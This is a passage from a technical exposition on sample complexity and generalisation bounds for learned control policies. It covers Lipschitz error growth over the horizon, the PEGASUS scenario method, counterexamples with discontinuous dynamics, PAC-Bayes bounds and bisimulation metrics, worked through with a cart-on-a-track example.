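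No better bound is possible from these constants alone. If the next state is L_x s + L_u a, and the two policies are L_π s and L_π s + η, every inequality above becomes an equality until a state reaches the edge of its range.

For the cart, though, the bound is far too pessimistic. Under the metric that adds the differences in position and velocity, L_x = 1.1 and L_u = 0.1. The policy −2p − 3v has L_π = 3, which gives K = 1.4. A second cart follows the same policy but always pushes 0.1 newtons harder to the right. After 18 steps, the bound on the distance between the two carts' states exceeds 8, the largest distance possible in the rectangle. After 50 steps, the bound is about 500,000. In reality, the second cart comes to rest five centimetres to the right of the first, and the distance between their states never exceeds 0.05. The bound is so loose because K combines the slopes of the dynamics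 and the policy as if the policy always made errors worse, whereas this policy corrects them.

### Fixing the random numbers in advance

Running the controller in closed loop also violates premise 4, that the training states are independent draws from the distribution the controller will encounter, because states recorded under one policy are not a sample of the states another policy would visit.

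Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, found a way around this for controllers trained in a simulator. A simulator of a random system normally draws random numbers as it runs. Ng and Jordan instead supply them from outside, so the next state is g(s, a, ξ), where ξ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For example, if the cart's wheels lose a random share of the force, up to half, the new velocity might be v + 0.1a(1 − ξ/2).

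A *scenario* is a starting state together with one random number for every step. Each policy has exactly one trajectory in a given scenario. The learner draws m scenarios, runs every candidate policy on the same m scenarios, and keeps the policy with the highest average return. For discounted returns, Ng and Jordan cut the trajectories off once the remaining rewards can add at most ε/2. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 1, this happens after about 530 steps.

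The policy affects which states are visited, but not the distribution of scenarios. A scenario can therefore replace a training state in the standard argument, and premise 4 holds again. We can also use one set of scenarios to score any number of policies, just as we can use one recording for single decisions.

This requires a simulator whose random numbers the learner can control. Most simulation programs allow it, but a physical machine doesn't, because nobody can replay the same gust of wind for a second policy. The sample size m is the number of scenarios, not the number of simulator runs, so testing a million policies on 30 scenarios takes 30 million runs.

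Results are much worse when the learner can't fix the random numbers and every interaction counts towards its sample total. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that can query a simulator for a random next state from any state and action. The number of queries they need depends on the *spanning capacity* of the policy class, roughly the number of different state–action pairs that its policies can reach in a deterministic system. A bounded spanning capacity is necessary and sufficient for learning, up to a factor of H times the logarithm of the number of policies.

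*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (2026) studies a weaker form of access, in which the learner can only restart from a fixed distribution μ. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with H, even if the class contains an optimal policy and no policy visits any state much more often than μ does. Under a stricter condition that limits the probability of each transition relative to μ, the growth is exponential in √H.

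### Two actions and infinitely many

If the motor had only two settings, full left and full right, any simple class of policies would have uniform convergence over scenarios, no matter how irregular the dynamics were.

With two actions and 50 steps, a policy might have to act in at most 2⁵⁰ − 1 states per scenario, or about 10¹⁸ states across a thousand scenarios. The *VC dimension* of a two-action class is the size of the largest set of states on which its policies can produce every combination of actions. A class of VC dimension d produces at most about n^d combinations on n states, so here the logarithm of the number of combinations is at most about 42d. The number of scenarios needed is polynomial in d and the effective horizon and does not depend on the size of the state space. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) proved a result of this kind in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable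 Trajectories*, using explicit trees of possible trajectories, and Ng and Jordan extended it to scenarios.

Restricting the learner to a policy class matters here. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, give a method that finds a nearly optimal action in any state without a policy class. Its running time doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is exponential in the horizon, and they prove that this exponential dependence is unavoidable without further assumptions.

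With infinitely many actions, a simple policy class is no longer enough to guarantee generalisation. Ng and Jordan prove this with policies that choose the same action in every state. In their example, every action from the starting state leads to a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy has a value of 0. The simulator assigns each action i a set U_i, made up of finitely many intervals with a total length of one half. Action i leads to −1 if the simulator's random number ξ falls in U_i and to 1 otherwise. There is one action for every such set whose intervals have rational end points.

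For any finite number of scenarios, some U_i contains none of the random numbers drawn. The policy that always chooses action i then earns 1 in every scenario, although its true value is 0. If the simulator used the rule "−1 when ξ is at most 0.5" for all actions, every policy would get the same estimate and the problem would disappear. So the failure depends on how the simulator turns random numbers into outcomes, and a condition on the policy class alone cannot rule it out.

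Ng and Jordan's main theorem therefore puts conditions on the *realisable dynamics*, the functions f_π(s, ξ) = g(s, π(s), ξ) for all policies π in the class. The state is a point in a d_S-dimensional cube. For each coordinate, the functions that give its next value must have a pseudo-dimension of at most d and be Lipschitz with a common constant B. The reward must be Lipschitz with a constant B_R. The required number of scenarios is then polynomial in d, d_S, the number of random inputs per step, the effective horizon and R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest reward. It depends only logarithmically on 1/δ, B and B_R/R_max.

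The logarithm of B comes from the covering step. Nesting H functions can multiply an error by about B^H, so the proof covers the one-step functions to an accuracy of about ε/B^H. A class of pseudo-dimension d has an entropy of order d log(1/ε₀) at accuracy ε₀, so B^H enters the entropy as H log B. A further factor of H appears because the proof covers each time step separately, as if the controller could switch policies at every step.

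The functions must be Lipschitz in ξ as well as in the state. A gradual loss of force satisfies this condition, but a slip that happens exactly when ξ is at most 0.2 does not, because the next velocity jumps at ξ = 0.2.

Ng and Jordan used a five-by-five maze to test the effect of a complicated simulator. The maze had 65,536 possible policies, and moves went in a random direction 20% of the time. They compared an ordinary simulator with one that had the same transition probabilities but first scrambled each random number. The scrambled version led to slightly worse policies, as they had predicted.

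### Learning to ride a bicycle

Their larger experiment used a bicycle simulator by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm. The task is to ride to a goal one kilometre away. The state has six variables, including the bicycle's tilt and the handlebar angle. The two actions are the torque on the handlebars and the sideways shift of the rider's weight. Random noise disturbs this shift. The bicycle falls over if it tilts by more than 12 degrees.

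Ng and Jordan chose 15 features of the state by hand. Each of the two actions was a smooth function of its own weighted sum of these features, so a policy had 30 weights. They adjusted the weights by gradient ascent on just 30 scenarios of 500 steps, with extra rewards for progress towards the goal, and repeated this procedure ten times.

They then tested each of the ten policies on 50 rides. The policies' median distances ridden to the goal ranged from 0.995 to 1.07 kilometres, and the longest of the 500 rides was also about 1.07 kilometres. A ride can be shorter than a kilometre because the goal has a radius of ten metres. Randløv and Alstrøm had reported distances of about seven kilometres, and 1.7 kilometres for their single best trial.

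The main theorem doesn't explain this success, because the task breaks its Lipschitz conditions. A fall at a tilt of 12 degrees changes the outcome abruptly, and Ng and Jordan limited the size of their gradient steps to avoid trouble near such jumps. They point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a reward of 1 on one side of a line and 0 on the other is acceptable if no policy concentrates its states too densely anywhere. The reward then lies between two Lipschitz functions that differ only in a thin strip, which the state rarely enters.

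### One jump can destroy the guarantee

Bartlett and Tewari (2006), in *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics*, show that a single discontinuity can be enough to make learning impossible. In their example the state is a number between −1 and 1, the reward equals the state, and each policy moves the state s to f(s). Each policy has its own finite set T of positive numbers, and its function f works as follows:

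- If s is negative, f(s) = −1.
- If s is zero, f(s) = 0.
- If s is positive, f(s) is slightly below zero, except that a narrow spike rises to exactly zero at each point of T.

The spikes have slope 1. Between spikes, f falls at most ε₁/|T| below zero, where |T| is the number of points in T and ε₁ is any small positive number fixed in advance. Every f is therefore Lipschitz with constant 1 except at zero, where it jumps.

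A cart starting at a point of T would move to zero and stay there. From any other positive start, it would move slightly below zero and then to −1, where it would stay. The two returns differ by about γ²/(1 − γ), the discounted total of 1 per step from the second step onwards.

For a single step, this policy class is very simple. Any two policies differ by at most ε₁ on positive states and agree on all others, so any one of them is an ε₁-cover of the whole class. But after two steps, the policies can separate any finite set of starting states from all the others.

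The learner sees n starting states from an unknown distribution and has to choose T. If the distribution is spread evenly over far more than n points, the best policy has a spike at every one of them, but the learner knows only those in the sample. Bartlett and Tewari prove that for every learning method there is a distribution on which its expected regret, measured against the best policy in the class, is at least

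γ²/(1 − γ) − 2ε₁.

With γ = 0.99 and ε₁ = 0.01, this is about 97.99, close to the worst possible value of about 98.01, which the learner would get by always ending up at −1. More data doesn't help, because for any sample size there is a distribution spread over a larger set.

The class has a finite *fat-shattering dimension* at every scale, which would guarantee uniform convergence in ordinary supervised learning. This dimension is defined like the pseudo-dimension, except that functions must lie above or below each threshold by a given margin. Bartlett and Tewari also construct a class, which they admit is more contrived, with a pseudo-dimension of only 1. Its policies encode the whole set T in the digits of one tiny number, mix these digits with those of the starting state in the first step, and decode them in the second. The regret is again at least γ²/(1 − γ) minus a small constant.

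### Counting arithmetic operations instead

Bartlett and Tewari also give a condition that guarantees learning without any smoothness. A policy must have finitely many parameters, d in total, and programs must be able to compute the policy, the next state and the reward in at most τ operations each. The permitted operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison. With rewards between 0 and R, a number of simulated trajectories of order

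R² H d τ / ((1 − γ)² ε²) · log(R / (ε(1 − γ)))

is then enough for an expected regret of at most 3ε, plus any error in the search for the best-scoring policy.

The proof treats a whole simulated trajectory as one program with at most 6τH operations. A theorem by Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum bounds the complexity of a class by the number of operations needed to compute its members. Here it bounds the pseudo-dimension of the returns by 4d(6τH + 3), which grows only linearly with the horizon H and has no K^H term.

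Because the condition allows comparisons, it covers the non-Lipschitz policy that switches from +10 to −10 newtons at the middle of the track. It also covers linear systems with unbounded actions, where Bartlett and Tewari note that the uniform Lipschitz condition fails. But it excludes exact exponentials, which Ng and Jordan used in their bicycle policies.

The sample size does not depend directly on the number of state variables, but computing the next state of a linear system with d_S variables takes on the order of d_S² operations. The constants are also large. With two parameters, ten operations per program and 50 steps, the bound on the pseudo-dimension is 24,024.

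Smoothness is therefore one sufficient condition among several. A few parameters and a short program can replace it, but a small pseudo-dimension alone cannot.

### What the horizon costs

The class of all L-Lipschitz policies has infinite pseudo-dimension, so Ng and Jordan's theorem does not apply to it. The covering argument still applies, but it needs a much finer list. When K is above 1, the trajectories of a policy and its near copy stay within ε of each other for H steps only if the policies' actions differ by no more than about ε(K − 1)/(L_u K^H). The list must therefore be finer than for a single decision by a factor of about K^H, up to a factor independent of H.

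Dividing ε by K^H increases the entropy by an amount that depends on the policy class. If p parameters describe each policy, the entropy is of order p log(1/ε), so the increase is of order H log K per parameter. For the class of all L-Lipschitz policies on a state with d variables, the entropy is of order (L/ε)^d, so it grows by a factor of K^(Hd). Even with K = 1.2, the second increase is much larger than the first when H is large.

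| Steps | K^H | Added to the entropy, per parameter | Factor on the entropy of the full class, two state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 38 |
| 25 | 95 | 4.6 | 9,100 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 9.1 | 83 million |
| 100 | 83 million | 18.2 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |

If K is below 1, there is no such growth. At K = 0.9, for example, the distance between the two trajectories stays below 10 L_u η for any horizon.

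The cart has K = 1.2 when its policies change the force by at most one newton per unit of distance. This example uses the policies −k₁p − k₂v, with both gains between 0 and 1, and requires a gap of at most 0.3 in the reward at step 50, with 95% confidence. Allowing 0.1 for the difference between a policy and its copy requires their forces to agree to within 0.00004 newtons. About 45,500 values for each gain are enough to achieve this. The list then has two billion policies, but its entropy is only 21, so about 1,300 simulated trajectories suffice.

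The constants in Ng and Jordan's proof give roughly 240 million scenarios for the same class and gap, though Ng and Jordan say they made no serious attempt to tighten the polynomial factors. For the class of all 1-Lipschitz policies, the sharper count from the single-decision case gives about a trillion trajectories, which would take one cart 160,000 years to run at five seconds each.

A variation on Bartlett and Tewari's example shows that uniform convergence can really require this much data. The action is again the next state, so K = L_π, but a slope of 1.2 replaces the jump at zero. A negative state s moves to 1.2s, or to −1 if 1.2s is lower. Given 9,100 evenly spaced starting points between 0 and 1, a 1.2-Lipschitz policy can send each one to either 0 or −0.00013, independently of its neighbours. A state at 0 stays there, while a state at −0.00013 gets 1.2 times as far from zero at every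 step and reaches −1 at step 50.

Suppose the training sample is 4,550 of the marked points, drawn at random. The policy that sends exactly these points to 0 succeeds on the whole training sample, but it ends at −1 from at least half of all marked points. So 4,550 trajectories are too few for uniform convergence, even with a single state variable. With two state variables, the marked points form a grid of 83 million, and half that number of trajectories is too few. A learner might still succeed by a method that doesn't rely on uniform convergence.

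In continuous time, the sample size in *Sample and Computationally Efficient Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) also grows exponentially with the length of the run. The paper notes that other recent work on continuous-time systems has the same dependence.

### The same constant in reinforcement learning

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, apply these ideas to reinforcement learning, in which a learner improves its policy using the rewards it receives. A problem is *reparameterizable* if its randomness can be separated from the policy, as in a scenario. Wang and colleagues assume that the policy is Lipschitz in both the state and its own parameters, and that the dynamics and reward are also Lipschitz. Their growth constant ν is the same as K.

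They first bound how fast the return can change with the parameters. The Lipschitz constant of a return over T steps is

β = L_r L_u Λ Σ γ^t (K^t − 1)/(K − 1),

where the sum runs from t = 0 to T and Λ is the policy's Lipschitz constant in its parameters. This is the solved error recursion with Λ in place of η, added up over the run. With m parameters and n training episodes, the Rademacher average is then of order β√(m/n).

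In this bound the horizon enters through K^T itself, whereas in the parametric covering bound it enters only through the logarithm. The difference arises because Wang and colleagues' bound on the Rademacher average does not use the fact that returns are bounded. If all returns lie in a range of length c, the returns of two policies can't differ by more than c, so the class need not be covered at any coarser scale. Dudley's integral then gives a term of order c√(m log(β/c)/n) when β is much larger than c.

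The same recursion covers a change of environment after training. If the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones by at most ζ at each step, ζ replaces L_u η, and the expected return changes by at most L_r ζ Σ γ^t (K^t − 1)/(K − 1). The bound on an error in the starting state grows as K^t. With K = 1.2, a starting error of one centimetre gives a bound of 91 metres after 50 steps. More training episodes don't reduce either term.

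Wang and colleagues tested the link between smoothness and generalisation with 128 training episodes of 128 steps. They made a neural network policy smoother by raising the temperature of its last layer from 0.001 to 1,000, which reduced a measure of its steepness from 2.2 million to about 33,000, a factor of 67. The gap between training and test returns fell only from 0.554 to 0.471, and not steadily. Smoother policies generalised slightly better, but by far less than a bound proportional to a power of the steepness would suggest.

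### Bounds that replace K with something else

Wang and colleagues also give a *PAC-Bayes* bound, a type of guarantee that several recent papers on control have developed further. The learner starts from a probability distribution over controllers, the prior, and uses the data to choose another, the posterior. The bound depends on how far the posterior departs from the prior, and no longer directly on the size of the class.

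Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, treat each recorded sequence of disturbances as one sample, much like a scenario. They assume that the dynamics are known and already stable, or stabilised by a simpler controller. They then use neural controllers that keep the system stable for every setting of their parameters, in the sense that disturbances of finite total size have effects of finite total size. For a controller θ drawn from the posterior Q, with prior P and S recorded sequences, the expected cost exceeds the training cost by at most

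(1/λ) [log(Q(θ)/P(θ)) + log(1/δ)] + λC²/(8S)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Q(θ) and P(θ) are probability densities here, λ is a positive number fixed in advance, and C is an upper limit on the cost. Costs without a limit have to go through a function that levels off at C.

Neither K nor the horizon appears in this formula, but sensitivity to the parameters can still affect the bound through the ratio Q(θ)/P(θ). Suppose good controllers occupy a region of the parameter space that is narrower by a factor of K^H in each of p directions. A posterior concentrated on that region has a density higher by a factor of K^(pH), which adds (pH log K)/λ to the bound. This is the same dependence on the horizon as before for a parametric class. Stability helps if it keeps the region of good controllers wide. However, the stability guarantee assumes that the total disturbance is finite, which rules out,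 for example, independent Gaussian noise that continues forever.

*PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Luo, Pu and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirements of known dynamics and bounded costs. It extends *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026) to nonlinear systems. The learner runs each controller in a finite list n times, then chooses a distribution over the list. The dynamics and controllers need not be Lipschitz or even continuous, but their outputs may grow no faster than a power of their inputs.

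The gap still depends on the horizon through a constant B_c, which bounds the expected square of the total cost. Luo and colleagues compute B_c step by step from a bound on the size of the state. When growth is linear, each step multiplies this bound by a factor of the same form as K and adds a term for the noise. With an optimal choice of λ, the gap is proportional to √(B_c/n). Because costs are quadratic, √B_c grows like the square of the bound on the state, so multiplying that bound by 1.2 at each step contributes a factor of about 83 million over 50 steps. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that B_c can be very conservative, though it can stay moderate for some stable systems. On a compact state space with bounded actions, the cost is bounded, which limits this growth.

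Another way to reduce the entropy is to let the control depend on time alone. In *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism–AI Coupled Dynamical Systems*, Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study bounded control signals u(t) with a fixed Lipschitz constant, and use the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem to show that this class is compact. Since time is a single variable, the entropy is of order 1/ε however many variables the state has. But a control signal fixed in advance cannot respond to disturbances. Song and colleagues also account for the difference between a numerical simulation and the continuous system it approximates, an error missing from the scenario argument. In their experiments with an epidemic model, solvers with different step sizes reached similar training losses but differed in how accurately they reproduced the true trajectory.

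Finally, random noise in the actions can remove K^H from the difference in expected returns. For randomised policies with noise of size σ, *A Representation Optimization Dichotomy, Lie-Algebraic Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds how fast the expected discounted return changes with the policy's parameters by a constant times 1/(σ(1 − γ)²). At an effective horizon of 100 steps, (1 − γ)⁻² is 10,000, while K^H with K = 1.2 is about 83 million.

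Suppose two policies for the cart set mean forces that differ by at most 0.01 newtons in any state, and each adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one newton. Their force distributions overlap so much that one can pair the random draws to make both policies apply the same force in the same state with a probability of at least 99.6%. The two carts then follow identical trajectories until the first disagreement, and the probability of any disagreement in 50 steps is at most 20%. The expected average rewards therefore differ by at most 0.2, with no assumption about the smoothness of the dynamics.

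This pairing bounds the difference in expected returns, but not the difference within a fixed scenario, where the earlier growth can still occur. To benefit from the bound, a learner should therefore search a finite list of policies instead of the whole class. The noise also makes the control less precise. Reducing σ limits this effect but requires a proportionally finer list.

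## Choosing the distance measure and the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz assumption rules out very little until we specify a metric and a constant. Both affect which policies belong to the class and how many balls are needed to cover the state space, so both affect the required sample size.

The *discrete metric* puts any two different states at distance 1. Under this metric, every policy for the cart is Lipschitz with L = 20, because no two forces differ by more than 20 newtons. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, prove that any bounded function is Lipschitz under this metric. The class therefore includes even the controller that only replays the recorded forces. Premise 2 of the standard argument holds, but premise 1 fails because a ball of radius one half contains only one state, so no finite number of such balls covers the rectangle.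 The argument therefore gives no guarantee under this metric.

At the other extreme, we could put all states at distance zero from each other. This is a *pseudometric*, which is like a metric except that different points may be at distance zero. A single ball now covers the whole state space, but only constant policies are Lipschitz. A useful distance has to lie between these extremes, with states close together if they need similar actions and far apart if they don't.

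### Rescaling velocity

Suppose the distance between two states of the cart is the difference in position plus c times the difference in velocity. An L-Lipschitz policy may then change its force by up to L newtons for each metre of difference in position and cL newtons for each metre per second of difference in velocity. The policy −2p − 3v has a Lipschitz constant of 2 or 3/c, whichever is larger. The table uses this constant as L and gives the smallest number of balls that the first covering bound needs for a tolerance of 2 newtons.

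| Weight c | L | Steepest change with position | Steepest change with velocity | Balls needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 2,880 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 288 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 192 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 12,800 |

Every row has the same policy but a different policy class. The last row shows the effect of recording velocity in centimetres per second and adding the raw numbers. Its constant is lower than the second row's, but it needs 44 times as many balls because the class includes policies that react very sharply to velocity. The best weight, 1.5, is the ratio of the policy's two gains, so a designer would have to know that ratio roughly in advance.

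More drastic changes of description can do more damage. *Nonparametric Contextual Bandits in an Unknown Metric Space* (Wanigasekara and Yu, 2019) considers a learner that repeatedly picks one of many options and sees its reward. Relabelling the options can turn a smooth reward function into one that repeats many times. The function is still Lipschitz, but its constant is much larger, and methods that rely on the given metric learn more slowly. The paper's method ignores the labels and uses observed rewards to estimate how similar the options are. This requires extra trials at first, but in the paper's simulations they are worthwhile when there are many options and the run is long.

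The metric also matters in closed loop. Under the original metric the cart has K = 1.4, which gave a bound of about 500,000 on the distance between two carts that stay within 0.05 of each other. If we instead define the distance as |2Δp + Δv| + |Δp + Δv|, where Δp and Δv are the differences in position and velocity, then away from the limits each step under −2p − 3v multiplies the first term by 0.9 and the second by 0.8, so two carts under this policy always approach each other. For the second cart, which pushes 0.1 newtons harder, the error recursion now gives a bound of 0.2 for any horizon, and the true distance settles at 0.15. This calculation uses the Lipschitz constant of the whole closed-loop step, 0.9, because adding separate constants for dynamics and policy would still give a K of at least 1. The metric suits this policy, but another policy might need a different one.

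### Metrics built from rewards and transitions

One can derive the distance from the task instead of choosing weights by hand. A *bisimulation relation* groups states so that, for every action, any two states in a group give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group. For the cart, some sequence of forces distinguishes almost any two states, so nearly every state forms its own group. A distance of 0 within groups and 1 between them is therefore close to the discrete metric.

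A *bisimulation metric* measures the degree of difference instead. It satisfies

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ W_d(s, s′, a) ],

where R is the reward and W_d is the *Wasserstein distance* between the two distributions of next states. To find the Wasserstein distance, pair the outcomes of one distribution with those of the other so that the average distance d within pairs is as small as possible. Since d appears on both sides, one computes it by repetition, starting with d = 0 everywhere. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error after n rounds is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ).

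Le Lan and colleagues study which functions are Lipschitz under which metrics. They prove that Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, is Lipschitz in s with constant 1 under the bisimulation metric. This holds because two states' values for the same action can differ only through the immediate reward and the later values, and the two terms in the metric's formula bound these differences.

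The *lax* bisimulation metric lets each action in one state match a different action in the other. It makes V* Lipschitz, but not Q*. For the cart, the state (1, 0), one metre right of the middle and at rest, mirrors (−1, 0). Matching each force with its opposite makes the two states equivalent, so their lax distance is zero and they have the same optimal value. But a policy that is Lipschitz under the lax metric must apply the same force in both, and any force that pushes one cart towards the middle pushes the other away from it. A metric suitable for estimating values can therefore be unsuitable for a policy class. The ordinary bisimulation metric assigns the mirror states a positive distance, because the same force has different effects on them.

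Le Lan and colleagues also list the computational complexity of these metrics, given a complete model with S states and A actions. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and factors that depend on γ and the desired accuracy.

| Metric | What it compares | What it makes Lipschitz | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | rewards and transitions for each action | Q* | A·S⁵ |
| Bisimulation for one policy | rewards and transitions under that policy | that policy's Q-function | S⁵ |
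| Lax bisimulation | rewards and transitions for matched actions | V* | A²·S⁵ |
| Difference in Q* | optimal values | Q* | A·S² |
| Largest difference over all policies | values under every policy | every policy's Q-function | possibly NP-hard |

Dividing the cart's position and velocity into 100 intervals each gives 10,000 states, and S⁵ is then 10²⁰. The difference in Q* takes far less computation, but it requires the optimal values that learning is meant to produce.

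Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, found a faster exact method by treating each pair of states as one state of a larger problem, in which an opponent chooses how to pair the outcomes. On a grid game with 100 states, the standard iterative method took 5,298 seconds and the fastest version of the new method took 314. With 400 states, the standard method reached the two-hour time limit and the fastest new version ran out of memory.

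Exact bisimulation metrics also tend to separate too many states, because they treat two states as different if any action sequence, even a poor one, distinguishes them. Le Lan and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated problems with 200 states and five actions, estimating the value of each unsampled state from its nearest sampled neighbour. The lax metric gave the best estimates of V*, well ahead of the bisimulation metric, but failed to generalise for Q*, where the metric built from Q* itself did especially well.

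Other bisimulation metrics apply to a wider range of problems. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares states from two different systems, such as a simulator and a real machine. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) removes the discount factor, so distances can be infinite, and gives conditions under which they are finite.

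The standard argument also needs the state space to be compact under a metric defined from behaviour. This holds for the cart, because small changes in state cause small changes in discounted rewards, uniformly over all action sequences. Each sufficiently small ball in the original distance therefore fits inside a ball of the required radius in the new distance, so finitely many of the new balls cover the rectangle. But the result about Q* applies to values, and a policy that picks the highest-valued action may still jump where two actions are nearly tied.

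### Learned distances between images

When a state is an image, the sum of the absolute pixel differences is usually a bad distance measure. Suppose a camera shows the track as 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the cart is a black square of 100 pixels on white. Moving the cart from one end of the track to the other changes 200 pixels by 1, a distance of 200. Dimming the lights by a tenth changes each of the 9,900 white pixels by 0.1, a distance of 990. A policy that switches from +10 to −10 newtons between the two ends needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.1. With that constant, dimming the lights could change the force by any amount the motor allows.

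Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an *encoder*, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers called a code. Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), draws pairs of images and adjusts the encoder until the distance between the codes matches the difference in reward plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between the predicted next codes. Clouds that affect neither rewards nor later states should then have no effect on the code. To make this practical, they follow the current policy instead of taking the maximum over actions and assume normally distributed predictions, for which a version of the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula.

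These shortcuts weaken the link to the theory. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out that the exact bisimulation metric puts two observations at distance zero if they differ only in irrelevant noise, but the version tied to a policy may not, even when the policy is optimal. They tested five methods of this kind in 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC did worst overall, while DeepMDP, which trains an encoder to predict rewards and its own next code without any distance target, was a strong baseline. With normalised codes, DeepMDP scored 926 out of 1,000 on a task in which a robot finger turns an object, and DBC scored 96. Encoders trained on the distance target alone filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained to predict the next code. These methods' practical successes are therefore weak evidence that the learned distances are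 accurate.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, aim to learn a bisimulation relation instead of a distance. Their encoder must predict rewards, and its code must be as useful for predicting the next code as the full history of observations. They prove that an encoder that met both requirements perfectly would group histories by a bisimulation relation, though their noisy encoder can only approach this. An encoder that kept every detail would also meet both requirements, so the pressure to drop irrelevant details comes from the code's limited capacity. The method achieved the highest average return on a standard set of control tasks with moving backgrounds, but it doesn't supply a calibrated distance for a Lipschitz bound.

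Fitting the encoder to the training sample also complicates the statistics, because the standard argument requires a metric chosen before anyone sees the data. One remedy is to train the encoder on one part of the data and apply the covering bound only to the rest. The bound then holds even if the encoder is poor. But a poor encoder may give the same code to two images that need different actions, and then no policy in the class will perform well.

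### What data reveal about the constant

Once the metric is chosen, one way to estimate L from the data is to divide the difference in force by the distance between the states for each pair of recorded states, and take the largest of these slopes. Even without measurement errors, this estimate is only a lower bound on the operator's Lipschitz constant.

Without further assumptions, no finite sample gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the policy could have a narrow spike between recorded states without changing any record. For example, if an operator applies +10 newtons on the left and −10 on the right, with a steady change across the middle millimetre of the track, the true constant is 20,000 newtons per metre. Among 1,000 states drawn uniformly from the rectangle, the closest pair on opposite sides of the middle is typically about 0.06 units apart, so the largest observed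 slope is only about 350.

Noise, by contrast, can make the estimate too large. If each recorded force may be wrong by 0.1 newtons, two states 0.01 units apart can show a slope of 20 even when the true force is constant. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for bounded errors in both inputs and outputs. In this example, we would subtract 0.2 newtons from the difference in force before dividing, which brings the slope back to zero. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) handles normally distributed noise by finding the smallest constant for which some Lipschitz function plausibly fits the data. This gives a lower confidence bound that approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows. Keslin notes that an upper bound cannot be estimated unless every point has been sampled.

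Random sampling can bound how often slopes steeper than those observed occur. If none of 300 independently sampled pairs of states has a slope above some value, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of new pairs from the same distribution will exceed it. But the Lipschitz constant is the maximum slope over all pairs, and the slopes in that remaining 1% may be arbitrarily steep.

Estimates of the maximum itself need extra assumptions:

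- *Extreme-value statistics.* *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method that records the largest slope in each of many batches of pairs and fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. The upper end is the estimate of L. This assumes that the slopes already seen reveal the shape of the tail, which a spike missed by every batch would violate.
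- *Random sampling with extra regularity.* In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), the probability of missing the true constant by more than a margin δ is at most 3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where n is the number of samples, d the number of variables and κ a constant that depends on d. Halving the margin takes 8 times as many samples with two variables and 2,048 times as many with six.
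- *A limit on curvature.* *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) mentions that physics sometimes limits a second derivative, as a motor's maximum torque does. If the slope of a function of one variable changes by at most M per unit, and we measure the function without error at points h apart, the true constant exceeds the largest slope between neighbours by at most Mh/2.

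The last method gives a real upper bound, but it replaces an assumption about L with one about M. Any guarantee that depends on the operator's constant, or on the constants of unknown dynamics, therefore rests on an assumption that data can refute but not confirm.

### Learning without a known constant

A bound on the generalisation gap requires only the Lipschitz constant of the policy the learner selects, not the operator's, and the designer can limit the policy's constant. It is hard to choose that limit without knowing how steep a good policy has to be. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) addresses a similar problem in maximising an unknown function. It chooses a constant by rounding the largest observed slope up to the next value on a fixed grid. With enough random evaluations the chosen constant is large enough, but the number required depends on the unknown function.

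Structural risk minimisation avoids this problem by considering the Lipschitz constants 1, 2, 4 and so on, and applying a larger penalty to larger constants.

1. Let class k contain all policies with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2, .... Each class contains the one before it.
2. Allow class k a failure probability of δ/2^(k+1). Over all classes these add up to δ.
3. Apply the covering bound to each class. If M_k is the length of the list for class k, its gap is at most the penalty
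   G_k = 2ε + √((log M_k + log(2/δ) + (k + 1) log 2) / 2N).
4. Choose the policy and class with the smallest sum of training loss and penalty.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all these bounds hold at once, so the selected policy's expected loss is at most its training loss plus its penalty. For any policy π in any class k, that sum is at most π's training loss plus G_k, and π's training loss exceeds its expected loss by at most G_k. The selected policy's expected loss is therefore at most π's expected loss plus 2G_k.

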